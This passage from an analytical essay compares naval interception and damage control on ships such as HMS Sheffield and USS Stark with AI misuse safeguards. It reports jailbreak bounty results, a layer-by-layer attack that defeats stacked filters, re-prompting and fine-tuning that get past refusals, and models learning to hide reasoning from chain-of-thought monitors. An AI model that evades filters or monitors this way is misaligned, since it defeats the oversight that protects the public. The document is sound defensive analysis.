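The US-Iran war that began in early 2026 came closer to such a test, since Iran supplied many of the Houthis' weapons and has better ones of its own. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). In June the US military denied that Iran had struck any of its warships in the Strait of Hormuz (Pitas, 2026, *US military says none of its warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*).

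The claims became more specific in September. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, confirmed that Iran had launched ballistic missiles towards two of its warships. CENTCOM (2026) announced strikes on three Iranian tankers in response. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran claims missile strikes on US carrier, destroyer* (2026) reports Iran's claim that both ships were damaged and withdrew. A few days later Iran claimed hits on two destroyers. Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026) quotes CENTCOM as calling this "completely false" and saying that no US Navy warship had been struck. The American military has a motive to deny damage, but it would struggle to hide a crippled destroyer for long, so the denial is probably right, at least up to 10 September.

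Iran did apparently hit a less well-protected ship. Anadolu Agency's *US-contracted vessel struck in Iranian attack near Strait of Hormuz* reports that Iran attacked a vessel under contract to the United States that month with four drones and at least one missile, one of which hit it. The crew's injuries were minor. The Maritime Executive's *Eight U.S. Marines Were Injured in Iranian Strike on a Ship* seems to be about the same attack.

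Ships there also face mines, and their interceptors are useless against them. Fletcher (2026), in *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines*, describes American forces still fighting to clear mines from the strait at the end of November.

### What interception costs

Interception has worked, but its cost has become a budget problem. The SM-2, the standard long-range interceptor on American destroyers, costs about $2 million, and the newer SM-6 costs about $4 million. Simple attack drones are estimated to cost between a few thousand dollars and about $50,000. In January 2025 the US Navy said its ships had fired about 120 SM-2s and 80 SM-6s in the Red Sea campaign. At those prices, the 200 missiles cost about $560 million.

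A captain who fires a $2 million missile at a $20,000 drone is protecting the ship, so the missile's price should be weighed against the ship's value, not the drone's. For a destroyer worth $2.7 billion, the shot is worth its price if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by at least one in 1,350, even without counting the lives of the crew.

The price difference matters more over a long campaign. Suppose a destroyer carries 48 SM-2s and the crew fires two at each target. It can engage 24 drones before relying on its shorter-range weapons. The drones cost $480,000 in total and the interceptors cost $96 million. The ship normally has to return to port to reload, so an attacker can force it to leave without ever hitting it. Navies have responded by using cheaper weapons against easier targets, including guns, jamming and laser-guided rockets fired from aircraft.

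An AI provider has one advantage over a ship, because a filter costs little to run and doesn't run out as ammunition does. But attempts also cost the attacker little, and a working jailbreak, unlike a missile, can be reused until the provider blocks it.

Interceptors can also destroy the wrong target. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, though both airmen survived. A defender who acts on weaker evidence stops more attacks but also makes more mistakes. Refusals by AI models involve a similar trade-off, though a mistaken refusal does much less harm.

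After the Eilat, navies first tried to keep missiles from hitting their ships. Israel had chaff and jammers ready by 1973, and the US Navy put Phalanx into service in 1980. These are forms of prevention, and their closest counterparts in AI are filters and account monitoring. AI developers who followed this example would add more barriers around the model and have someone monitor them, but they would not yet be moving money from prevention to recovery. The argument for moving it has to come from ships whose defences failed.

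## HMS Sheffield, USS Stark and USS Samuel B. Roberts: damage control after a hit

Exocet missiles hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield in May 1982 and the American frigate USS Stark in May 1987, before either crew had fired a gun or launched any chaff. Sheffield sank, but Stark returned home. The frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts also survived after striking a mine, which interceptors could not have stopped, in April 1988.

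### What the crew does

After a hit, repair parties have to find out what is broken, which is hard when smoke fills the passages and the telephones do not work. These teams are based in different parts of the ship, each with its own locker of hoses, breathing sets and tools, so that one explosion is unlikely to disable them all. They report to a damage control headquarters, which tracks the state of the whole ship and decides what needs attention first.

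The crew then sets fire boundaries, the bulkheads (internal walls) and decks around the fire where they intend to stop it from spreading. They close and cool these boundaries and clear away anything on the safe side that could burn. Cooling is necessary because steel stops flames but conducts heat, and a hot enough deck can ignite the room above it. Inside the boundaries, hose teams fight the fire in shifts because a breathing set lasts only a short time.

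Almost all of this depends on the fire main, a loop of pipe that carries seawater around the ship. *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned* (Darwin, 1988) describes how it worked on Stark. Five electric pumps, each moving up to 1,000 gallons a minute, supplied the hoses, the magazine sprinklers and the cooling for the electronics. In normal cruising the valves stood open, so any pump could feed any hose, but a single break could drain pressure from the whole loop. At battle stations the crew closed three valves to split the main into separate port and starboard halves, so that if one half broke, the other still had water.

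*Fire-Fighting & Damage Control in Surface Warships*, a 1984 article by Dimmer and Woodfine from the British defence ministry and Royal Navy, gives a warship's priorities as "fight, float, move". But crews usually have to restore water pressure, power and communications before much else, because weapons need electricity and cooling water, and a sinking ship can't fight for long. During an attack, a captain may still send people to repair a radar while a fire is burning.

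### Sheffield loses its water

On 4 May 1982 two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets at the British task force near the Falkland Islands. HMS Glasgow, a destroyer like Sheffield, detected the aircraft and gave warning. Beedall's *Peace and the Royal Navy* quotes the British board of inquiry's finding that the warfare officer in Sheffield's operations room failed to react, "partly through inexperience, but more importantly from inadequacy". The officer responsible for air defence was having coffee elsewhere and his assistant had gone to the toilet. Officers on the bridge saw the missile coming but did not warn the crew.

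One missile hit HMS Sheffield's starboard side and broke the fire main near the point of impact. It also damaged the electrical supply and the forward generators, which disabled two of the fixed fire pumps. According to Dimmer and Woodfine, the crew tried to shut off the broken section and restart the remaining pumps, but they could not tell the valves apart in the thick black smoke. The whole ship had no water for its hoses. Beedall writes that the firefighters mostly had to cool the ship from outside with buckets.

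Portable pumps were supposed to cover this situation, and five of them, a gas-turbine model called the Rover, were available during the fire. Dunford and Brown, in *Portable Pumps*, traced what happened to each:

- The starting chain on Sheffield's own pump broke at once.
- The frigate HMS Arrow sent a second, which could not draw water from the flight deck. It was too big for the nearest hatch, so sailors removed a ladder to get it through the ship to the quarterdeck, where it eventually helped.
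- Helicopters delivered three more to the bow. One could not draw water because rags were blocking its hose, another had seized, and by the time the crew had set up the last, Arrow had come alongside and was supplying water directly.

Five spare pumps had therefore provided one useful pump, and that one late.

The crew was also badly organised. The board found that control of the firefighting "lacked cohesion", that nobody had set up an emergency headquarters and that it was unclear where the command was. After about four hours, with the fire threatening the ammunition, the captain ordered the crew off. The ship sank six days later. According to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2001), 20 people died and 26 were injured.

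It is hard to say whether a better crew would have saved Sheffield. A defence ministry reassessment in 2015 concluded that the warhead had exploded, reversing a decades-old official view that had made the loss look especially avoidable. The lack of water seems to have been the larger problem. A well-organised crew might have found the valves sooner, but it could not have put out the fire using only buckets.

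### Stark gets its water back

The US Navy (2018) has released the formal investigation that Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed within a month of the attack on Stark. A congressional committee also investigated, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* calls the Navy's version more authoritative because Navy investigators cross-examined everyone involved, while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

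Stark's failures before the hit were much like Sheffield's. On the evening of 17 May 1987, Stark's crew had an Iraqi fighter on radar for about ten minutes. The officer in charge of the operations room assumed it would fly past. The Phalanx gun was on standby, and its operator had gone to the toilet 19 minutes before the first missile struck and had not returned. Two of the five fire pumps were already out of order.

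The first missile broke the port side of the fire main and broke apart without exploding, scattering burning fuel across the ship. The second followed within 30 seconds and exploded just inside the hull. Together they carried about 600 pounds of propellant into the ship, which fed an intense fire in the crew's sleeping quarters. Pressure in the fire main collapsed and no pump was running.

The times below come from the Navy's investigation, except the last two, which are Darwin's. He puts the tug's arrival about an hour later than the Navy does.

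| Time after the first hit | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes | The crew has closed the doors and valves for battle |
| 21 minutes | The officer in charge of damage control reaches his headquarters |
| 29 minutes | Three pumps are running and the after part of the ship has water |
| 1 hour 54 minutes | The captain stops the engines so that a portable pump at the bow can draw water |
| 2 hours 21 minutes | A passing salvage tug comes alongside and starts cooling the missile magazine |
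| 4 hours 5 minutes | Firefighters aft run out of canisters for their breathing sets |
| 4 hours 25 minutes | The destroyer USS Waddell arrives with more supplies |
| About 13 hours | The main fires are under control |
| About 22 hours | The fires are out |

Stark's crew restored water pressure after 29 minutes, which was probably the main difference from Sheffield. They did this by closing valves to cut off the damaged section, but this also cut off the sprinklers in the forward magazine, which held the ship's missiles. When the magazine began to overheat, the captain ordered his crew to flood it, but they had no water to do so. They cooled it with a hose from the deck above until the tug could help. A hospital that disconnects part of its network to stop an intruder can face a similar problem if the disconnected part runs something that patients need.

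The fire boundaries held fairly well along the length of the ship, apart from one open door, but the fire spread upwards. Heat passed through a steel deck and ignited the radar equipment room within one or two hours, and about two hours later the fire reached the combat information centre above that. Neither deck had insulation underneath. Darwin also notes that the ship had no fire pump near the bow, partly because water flowing into a pump there can interfere with the sonar. Water from the firefighting accumulated and made the ship lean dangerously, by 16 degrees, and sailors cut holes in the bulkheads to drain it.

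Training helped a great deal. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Was Ready* (1988), the ship's crew had to pass damage control tests to be promoted, and 35 of those who survived the attack were qualified to lead a firefighting team at the scene. The ship needed them because the forward repair party had lost several of its senior members. Another U.S. Naval Institute account says that less than a week before the attack, firefighters had practised finding their way blindfolded from a fire to their stations. But *Stark Was Ready* says that no drill had been big enough to resemble the real fire.

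Stark was also lucky. The official allowance was 18 breathing sets and 108 canisters, but the ship had 34 sets and 331 canisters. Rear Admiral Carter, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, attributes the extra stock to an approaching inspection. At the rate the crew used canisters that night, 108 would have lasted little more than an hour. The tug happened to be passing, the ship never lost electrical power and the Iraqi pilot did not attack again.

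Carter also counts the first missile's failure to explode as luck. The Navy investigation found that it did more damage than the missile that exploded, because it carried burning fuel deeper into the ship, while much of the second missile's energy escaped through the hull. The failure may still have been lucky, since a warhead exploding deep inside the ship would probably have done even more damage.

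The attack on Stark killed 37 men, but nobody died or was seriously injured in the fight to save the ship. Stark sailed home to Florida that summer under its own power. However, it had lost most of its ability to fight. Phalanx, under local control, was the only part of its combat system still working after the fire, and the Navy first estimated that repairs would cost $142 million.

### Samuel B. Roberts hits a mine

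Samuel B. Roberts belonged to the same class as Stark. On 14 April 1988 its lookouts saw mines ahead in the Persian Gulf. The captain sent the crew to battle stations and was backing the ship out when it struck another mine. The explosion broke the keel, tore a hole roughly 15 feet across and flooded the engine room. Fire broke out at the same time.

The crew of USS Samuel B. Roberts mainly fought flooding. They braced the bulkheads next to the flooded spaces, pumped out water and tied steel cables across the cracked superstructure to hold it together. The main engines were useless, so the ship moved slowly out of the minefield on small auxiliary thrusters. After about five hours the crew had the fire and flooding under control. Ten sailors were injured and none died. The ship kept its radars and missile launcher. A heavy-lift vessel carried it home, and it later returned to service.

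After the attack on Stark, instructors at Guantanamo Bay made their largest fire drill harder, and the crew of Samuel B. Roberts went through the new version. *Stark Was Ready* reports that members of the crew gave those lessons part of the credit for saving the ship. That is good evidence that they found the training useful, though it can't show that a crew with the older training would have lost the ship. They also had the advantage, unlike Stark's crew, of already being at battle stations when the explosion came.

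Larger ships sometimes do better. In 1991 a mine tore a seven-by-ten-metre hole in the amphibious ship USS Tripoli, but according to Semaphore it stayed on station for almost a week as a command ship.

### Older than the missile

The US Navy had improved its damage control long before Exocet. It lost the carrier Lexington in May 1942 after fuel vapour exploded inside the ship, and over the next year it set up firefighting schools and adopted better methods. In March 1945 a Japanese aircraft bombed the carrier Franklin while armed and fuelled planes crowded its decks. About 800 men died, but the ship reached New York under its own power. Samuel Eliot Morison, the Navy's wartime historian, quoted in Semaphore, thought that neither Franklin nor many of the ships hit by kamikazes could have survived without the schools. He had no comparison group, but fires of this kind had destroyed carriers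 earlier in the war.

Carter counts 148 American destroyers and destroyer escorts in the Okinawa campaign. Kamikazes sank 15, put another 43 out of action and hit 14 that carried on fighting. Of the 72 ships hit, 57 (79%) stayed afloat, but 58 (81%) were lost or had to leave the battle. Damage control was much better at keeping ships afloat than at keeping them in the fight, as it later was on Stark.

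That result can support spending on either damage control or air defence. A fleet that keeps four-fifths of its damaged ships can repair and reuse them if the war lasts long enough. That is little help to a commander who needs the ships tomorrow and would do better to shoot down more aircraft. Carter favoured air defence, reasoning that once attackers got through a destroyer's defences, its survival depended on damage control and chance.

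### Did navies neglect it?

The Royal Navy had let its standards slip before 1982. Dimmer and Woodfine write that designers had forgotten some lessons of the Second World War while trying to save weight, cut costs and make ships more comfortable. Some of the improvements made after the Falklands War had been considered before it, but there was no money for them. Dunford and Brown write that there were so many fault reports on the Rover pump that officials had grown used to its unreliability. When they visited the repair centre, they found three pumps in appalling condition that had run for less than 37 hours in total.

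Trust in interception is less clearly to blame. Sheffield was also short of close-range weapons, so the Navy had not simply moved money from damage control to shooting down missiles. A more likely cause, besides cost, is the pre-war belief, reported by Dimmer and Woodfine, that a direct hit by a modern missile would leave a ship unable to fight and probably sink it. Hughes traced similar thinking to the atomic bomb. Such a belief can also be self-fulfilling, because a navy that expects every hit to be fatal has little reason to buy good pumps.

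The British response focused on what had gone wrong in Sheffield. Designers divided new ships into smoke-tight zones, each with at least one fire pump, and added diesel pumps that ran without the ship's electricity. They called for two more pumps than a major fire would require, assuming that one would be under repair and an attack would destroy another. Luminous paint marked the important valves, and thermal cameras let firefighters see through smoke. The Royal Navy's *HMS Medway hosts Falklands veteran for HMS Sheffield remembrance service* (2026) also lists better breathing apparatus and the removal of flammable materials among the changes.

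The US Navy was better prepared, but mainly for fuel fires. Most advances of the previous 20 years dealt with burning fuel, according to Darwin, and on more than 90% of ships the crew still fought fires in cabins, offices and electronics rooms by dragging hoses to them. After Stark, Congress provided $64 million for emergency equipment, and American ships received three times as many breathing sets. A Navy review panel recommended more valves in the fire main, better insulation and cables that would not burn. The panel, which was led by the Navy's own officials, also concluded, generously, that the Navy's survivability programme was already effective.

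In September 1988 the US Navy issued a survivability policy for surface ships. It told designers to treat survivability as a basic requirement, as important as stability or the combat system, rather than an extra to add if money was left. The policy set three levels of protection, with the lowest for small patrol and mine-warfare vessels. Carriers, cruisers and destroyers had to be able to cope with damage from missiles, torpedoes and mines. The policy made it harder to sacrifice survivability unnoticed during design, but it could not ensure that crews practised damage control.

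O'Neil, a retired US naval reserve captain, wrote in 1991 that ships would have to rely more and more on destroying attackers before they could fire, because weapons had improved faster than hulls. But he thought well-designed firefighting systems had usually been a good investment. He also warned that crews often failed to maintain damage control systems or deliberately bypassed them, and said designers should expect this.

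### A fire in port

On 12 July 2020 a fire started in a vehicle storage area of the amphibious ship USS Bonhomme Richard, which was in San Diego for maintenance. The ship had not been attacked, and city fire engines were close by. The fire burned for more than four days and did so much damage that the Navy scrapped the ship.

Fabey's *Series of 'causal factors' resulted in fire risk and damage* reports that the Navy's investigation found that risk had built up on board and that the response was ineffective. Most of the ship's fire stations were out of use for maintenance. The crew had failed in 14 consecutive drills to get water or foam onto the fire within the required time. A sailor who noticed a white haze near the start did not report it immediately because it did not smell of smoke. The ship had a foam system that could have slowed the fire, but nobody turned it on, partly because the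 crew did not know the system well enough.

After an arsonist burned the submarine USS Miami in a shipyard in 2012, the Navy wrote new rules for fires during maintenance. The investigation found that the commands responsible for Bonhomme Richard had not followed them properly. Fourteen failures in drills should have been enough warning, but nobody with the power to stop the maintenance work acted on them.

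### When recovery is possible

Judging from a few ships, five conditions seem to matter most. The crew has to be able to contain the damage, as it did along the length of Stark but not in Sheffield, where smoke spread almost everywhere. Someone has to work out quickly what is broken. Trained people have to be already aboard; Stark's crew worked for more than two hours before the first outside ship came alongside. The ship needs spare capacity that still works after the hit. The crew also needs time. Stark could stop its engines to run a pump, but Sheffield was in a war zone, where the ships helping it were also at risk of attack.

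Spare capacity is probably the easiest to overestimate. An inventory would have listed five portable pumps for Sheffield's firefighters, but the crew learned how many worked only when they tried to use them. Computer backups have the same weakness if nobody has tried to restore from them.

Even when all five conditions hold, damage control cannot undo what happens in the first seconds. According to the Royal Navy's account, the impact killed about half of those who died on Sheffield, and smoke and carbon monoxide killed the rest. Only stopping the missile would have saved those killed by the impact, though better smoke barriers and breathing sets might have saved some of the others.

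## Hosted models: refusals, filters and account bans

Some harm from AI misuse cannot be reversed, just as the deaths on impact aboard HMS Sheffield could not be. It therefore matters how much of that harm the provider of a hosted model can prevent with refusals, filters and bans.

### Refusal training

The usual way to train a model on raters' preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose between two answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

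P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Finally, the developer adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The developer pays for most of the refusal training before release, and each refusal afterwards costs almost nothing. The larger drawback is lost usefulness. A model that has learned to refuse too broadly will turn away a nurse who asks about overdoses, and suppressing the coding skills that help intruders would also take them away from ordinary programmers, who pay for them.

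The training makes a refusal likely when a request resembles those the raters saw. It does not remove the underlying knowledge, so an unfamiliar request can still elicit a harmful answer. Developers can instead take dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their November 2025 update that this looks more promising against complex tasks, such as developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But the datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of finding every harmful document.

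According to the same update, developers' own tests of safeguards on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 showed slow improvement, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the safeguards would have stopped about 93% of individual attempts.

### What the filters achieved

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed evidence on filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, models that here label text as harmful or harmless. The researchers began with a "constitution", an account of what the filters should block and allow. A language model used it to write many examples of harmful and harmless text, and the researchers trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier scores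 the text as the main model produces it, so it can cut an answer off partway. If a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the constitution and generate new examples.

The researchers first had 183 participants try to break an early version of the classifiers. Over two months, the participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Nobody found one that got detailed answers to all ten questions, but this version also blocked far too many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

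The filters cut successful attacks by about 95%, although the machine-written attempts could not adapt to them as a person would. Anthropic put a version of the filtered model online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. Four people got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced part of the weakness to the fact that the answer classifier never received the request, since some answers look harmless unless the reader knows the question. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better but needed 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to screen out obviously innocent traffic first, using little compute.

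The cheap screen that they settled on is a linear probe. As the main model writes, it computes a great many internal numbers, and the probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already done the expensive work, the probe needs almost no computing of its own. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system blocks an exchange if a combined score is too high:

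combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers tested each design by paying outsiders to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist. An attack counted as a serious breach if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system.

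| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the drop in added computation. The final system adds less than 1%, while the older pair may have added about 24%, the figure reported in 2025.

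Most of the drop in wrongful refusals came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the older pair they rebuilt for these tests had a rate of only 0.073%.

The new filters are certainly much cheaper than the older ones and probably stronger, though the evidence that they resist attack better is encouraging but thin. Testers found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three or four expected at the older system's rate of failure. If the new system were no better, a result that good would still occur about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. Still, nobody got all eight answers out of the final system, whereas four attacks on the older one had done so.

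Filters can also make a successful attack less useful, because the jailbreak needed to get past them may worsen the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but it scored 49% and 32.3% when the questions were put through two jailbreaks of a kind that had been a problem for the older filters. The researchers were only partly reassured, because the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that harms the answers less.

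Wrongful refusals are hard to eliminate because harmful and legitimate requests often concern the same subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter that anyone can download, makes this point about broad categories such as cyber abuse. The filter's constitution therefore also lists uses to protect, such as journalism and defensive analysis. The rarity of misuse makes the problem worse. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked exchanges in every million. If one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse, at least 490 of those 500 come from people with an innocent purpose, some of whom may be defending the systems that the filter is meant to protect.

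### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023. One measure of progress in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the time the institute's own specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak. According to uktech.news' *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), that time rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes in earlier tests to several hours.

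The British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system tested was still open to some kind of bypass and that protection varied between companies. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Cunningham and colleagues admit that experts outside their bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version that used two classifiers without the probe.

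Needing several hours of a specialist's time is a serious obstacle for a teenager or a small-time fraudster, who may not know a specialist, but a minor one for an intelligence service. So hardening seems to reduce the number of people who can misuse a hosted model more than it limits what the most capable of them can do. Automation could weaken that benefit if a tool built by experts became available to everyone else. But automated attacks tend to need many attempts, which gives the provider a chance to notice them even if it would have missed a single attempt.

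### Why layers fail together

Defence in depth works best when the layers fail independently, and two filters may not. The chance that an attack gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the second filter misses half of the attacks that the first missed, 5% do.

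Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Two classifiers that read the text tended to flag the same exchanges, and combining them brought only a modest improvement. The probe's results differed more from theirs, although it was trained on the same kind of data, and pairing it with one text classifier worked much better than pairing the two text classifiers. A provider that can add only one more filter should therefore probably choose one that works differently from those it already has. HMS Sheffield lacked this variety in its portable pumps, which were all of the same unreliable model.

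Layers can also fail because someone attacks them one at a time. Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, put input and output filters around a model and tried ordinary jailbreaks on a set of plainly dangerous requests, none of which succeeded. They then developed an attack against each layer in turn, and the combined attack succeeded 71% of the time. The attackers had time to find a separate weakness in each filter, so the filters' errors did not have to coincide. One remedy is to avoid telling users which layer blocked them, since knowing this lets an attacker work on one layer at a time.

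Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it to catch a harmful plan early. But Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers also train the model on what the monitor finds, the model may learn to leave the suspicious steps out of its reasoning and still produce the unwanted answer. Training meant to make the model safer would then make the monitoring less effective.

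### Watching accounts

Account monitoring is less exposed to some of these problems because it uses different information. Automated systems look for patterns over weeks of use and across groups of accounts. Investigators then read the suspicious conversations and decide whether the user is a criminal, a security researcher or a novelist. If they conclude that the accounts are being misused, the provider can close them and warn the victims, the authorities and other companies.

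A ban limits the number of tries. With the 7% chance of success per try worked out above, an attacker who loses the account after three tries succeeds about 20% of the time, compared with 50% after ten. The benefit disappears if opening another account is easy.

Investigators cost more than filters, and their work does not scale as well. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to keep their conversations and let staff read some of them. Bengio and colleagues note that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research.

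In the best-known case of detection, Anthropic staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in mid-September 2025. They concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using it to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published that November, estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Refusal training did not prevent this because the model accepted the tasks as legitimate security testing.

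Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, closed accounts as it identified them, told the affected organisations and brought in the authorities. It is unclear how long the attackers had been active before mid-September. They had copied data from a small number of their targets and left back doors in those systems. Banning the accounts cut off the attackers' access to the model, but it could not retrieve the data or close the back doors. Only the victims could do that, and Anthropic's warning let them start sooner. Anthropic also used what it learned to improve its classifiers, so detecting the attack helped with prevention too.

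### The accounts banned in October 2026

The two influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026, one Russian and one Iranian, had been running for longer. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced that the company had banned accounts behind both. The operators of both campaigns had connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, so the Russian operators had access even though OpenAI does not allow it from Russia.

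The Russian group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) dates one of the group's fakes to May, five months before OpenAI announced the bans. The operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian news report of one such event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

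Better refusals probably would not have stopped this. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and a request to tidy up a progress report looks like ordinary office work. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. But the reports gave OpenAI a description of the campaign in the operators' own words, including some successes they had made up. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". A strict filter that drove the operators to another tool might have left OpenAI without that evidence.

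The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The campaign therefore ran for more than 14 months before OpenAI announced the ban. The time to detection may have been shorter, since investigators may have been watching the accounts for part of that period and the first articles may not have involved ChatGPT.

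The ban did not take down any articles. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of them, removed the fake authors' pages, but when NPR reported on the case, another invented writer's posts were still on the American site Daily Kos. The operators also remained free to carry on. OpenAI noted that both campaigns resembled those from before AI and "used AI to make some of the workflows easier". Losing ChatGPT would slow the operators down only until they found another model or opened a new account.

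Detection of this kind still limits harm, because once the misuse is exposed, editors can check their contributors and readers can discount the story. But both companies learned of the misuse after it had begun to work. The provisional mapping compared account monitoring to a ship's sensors. If that comparison holds, these sensors gave little warning before the first hits and were most useful for shortening the attack.

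### Fable 5 and the November pause

Providers have looked for responses milder than a refusal. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology research and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes the classifiers as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. For some requests, a weaker model answers instead.

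This means a mistaken flag does less harm. A student whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets an answer, so Anthropic can act on weaker suspicion than it would need for an outright refusal. A dangerous request may still get some help, but from a less capable model. The arrangement works only while the weaker model is too weak to be dangerous, and it can leave a legitimate specialist with poor help on the hardest problems. The package also included compulsory data retention. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued that parts of the package did harm and that one badly judged element can discredit an otherwise thorough safety policy.

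By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Separately, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

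Holding back products is expensive, particularly for a company that had gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. The decision is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's managers think better filters are worth a lot. It is weaker evidence about where society should spend its next million dollars, because Anthropic can improve its own filters but cannot make a hospital test its backups. It would also take the blame if its model helped in an attack.

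Amodei writes that whether an AI system can be misused for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". This is largely true of hosted models, though the damage from a cyberattack also depends on the target. The pause applies only to Anthropic's models, not to other providers' models or to those that anyone can download.

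## Open-weight models: when safeguards can be removed

### What the developer gives up

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't filter their requests, ban them or take the model back. Forkast, a news site, reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes and can run on machines with no outside connection. A file of that size fits on one portable hard drive. If the developer later finds a weakness in the safeguards, it can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

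Refusal training does remain in the released weights, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Researchers have tried to make models resist this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred fine-tuning steps (small adjustments to the parameters) consistently defeat existing methods.

Often the user does not need to go that far. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the model occasionally refused, and that the testers got past this by asking again a few times. British and American government testers also assessed Kimi K3, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says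 that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

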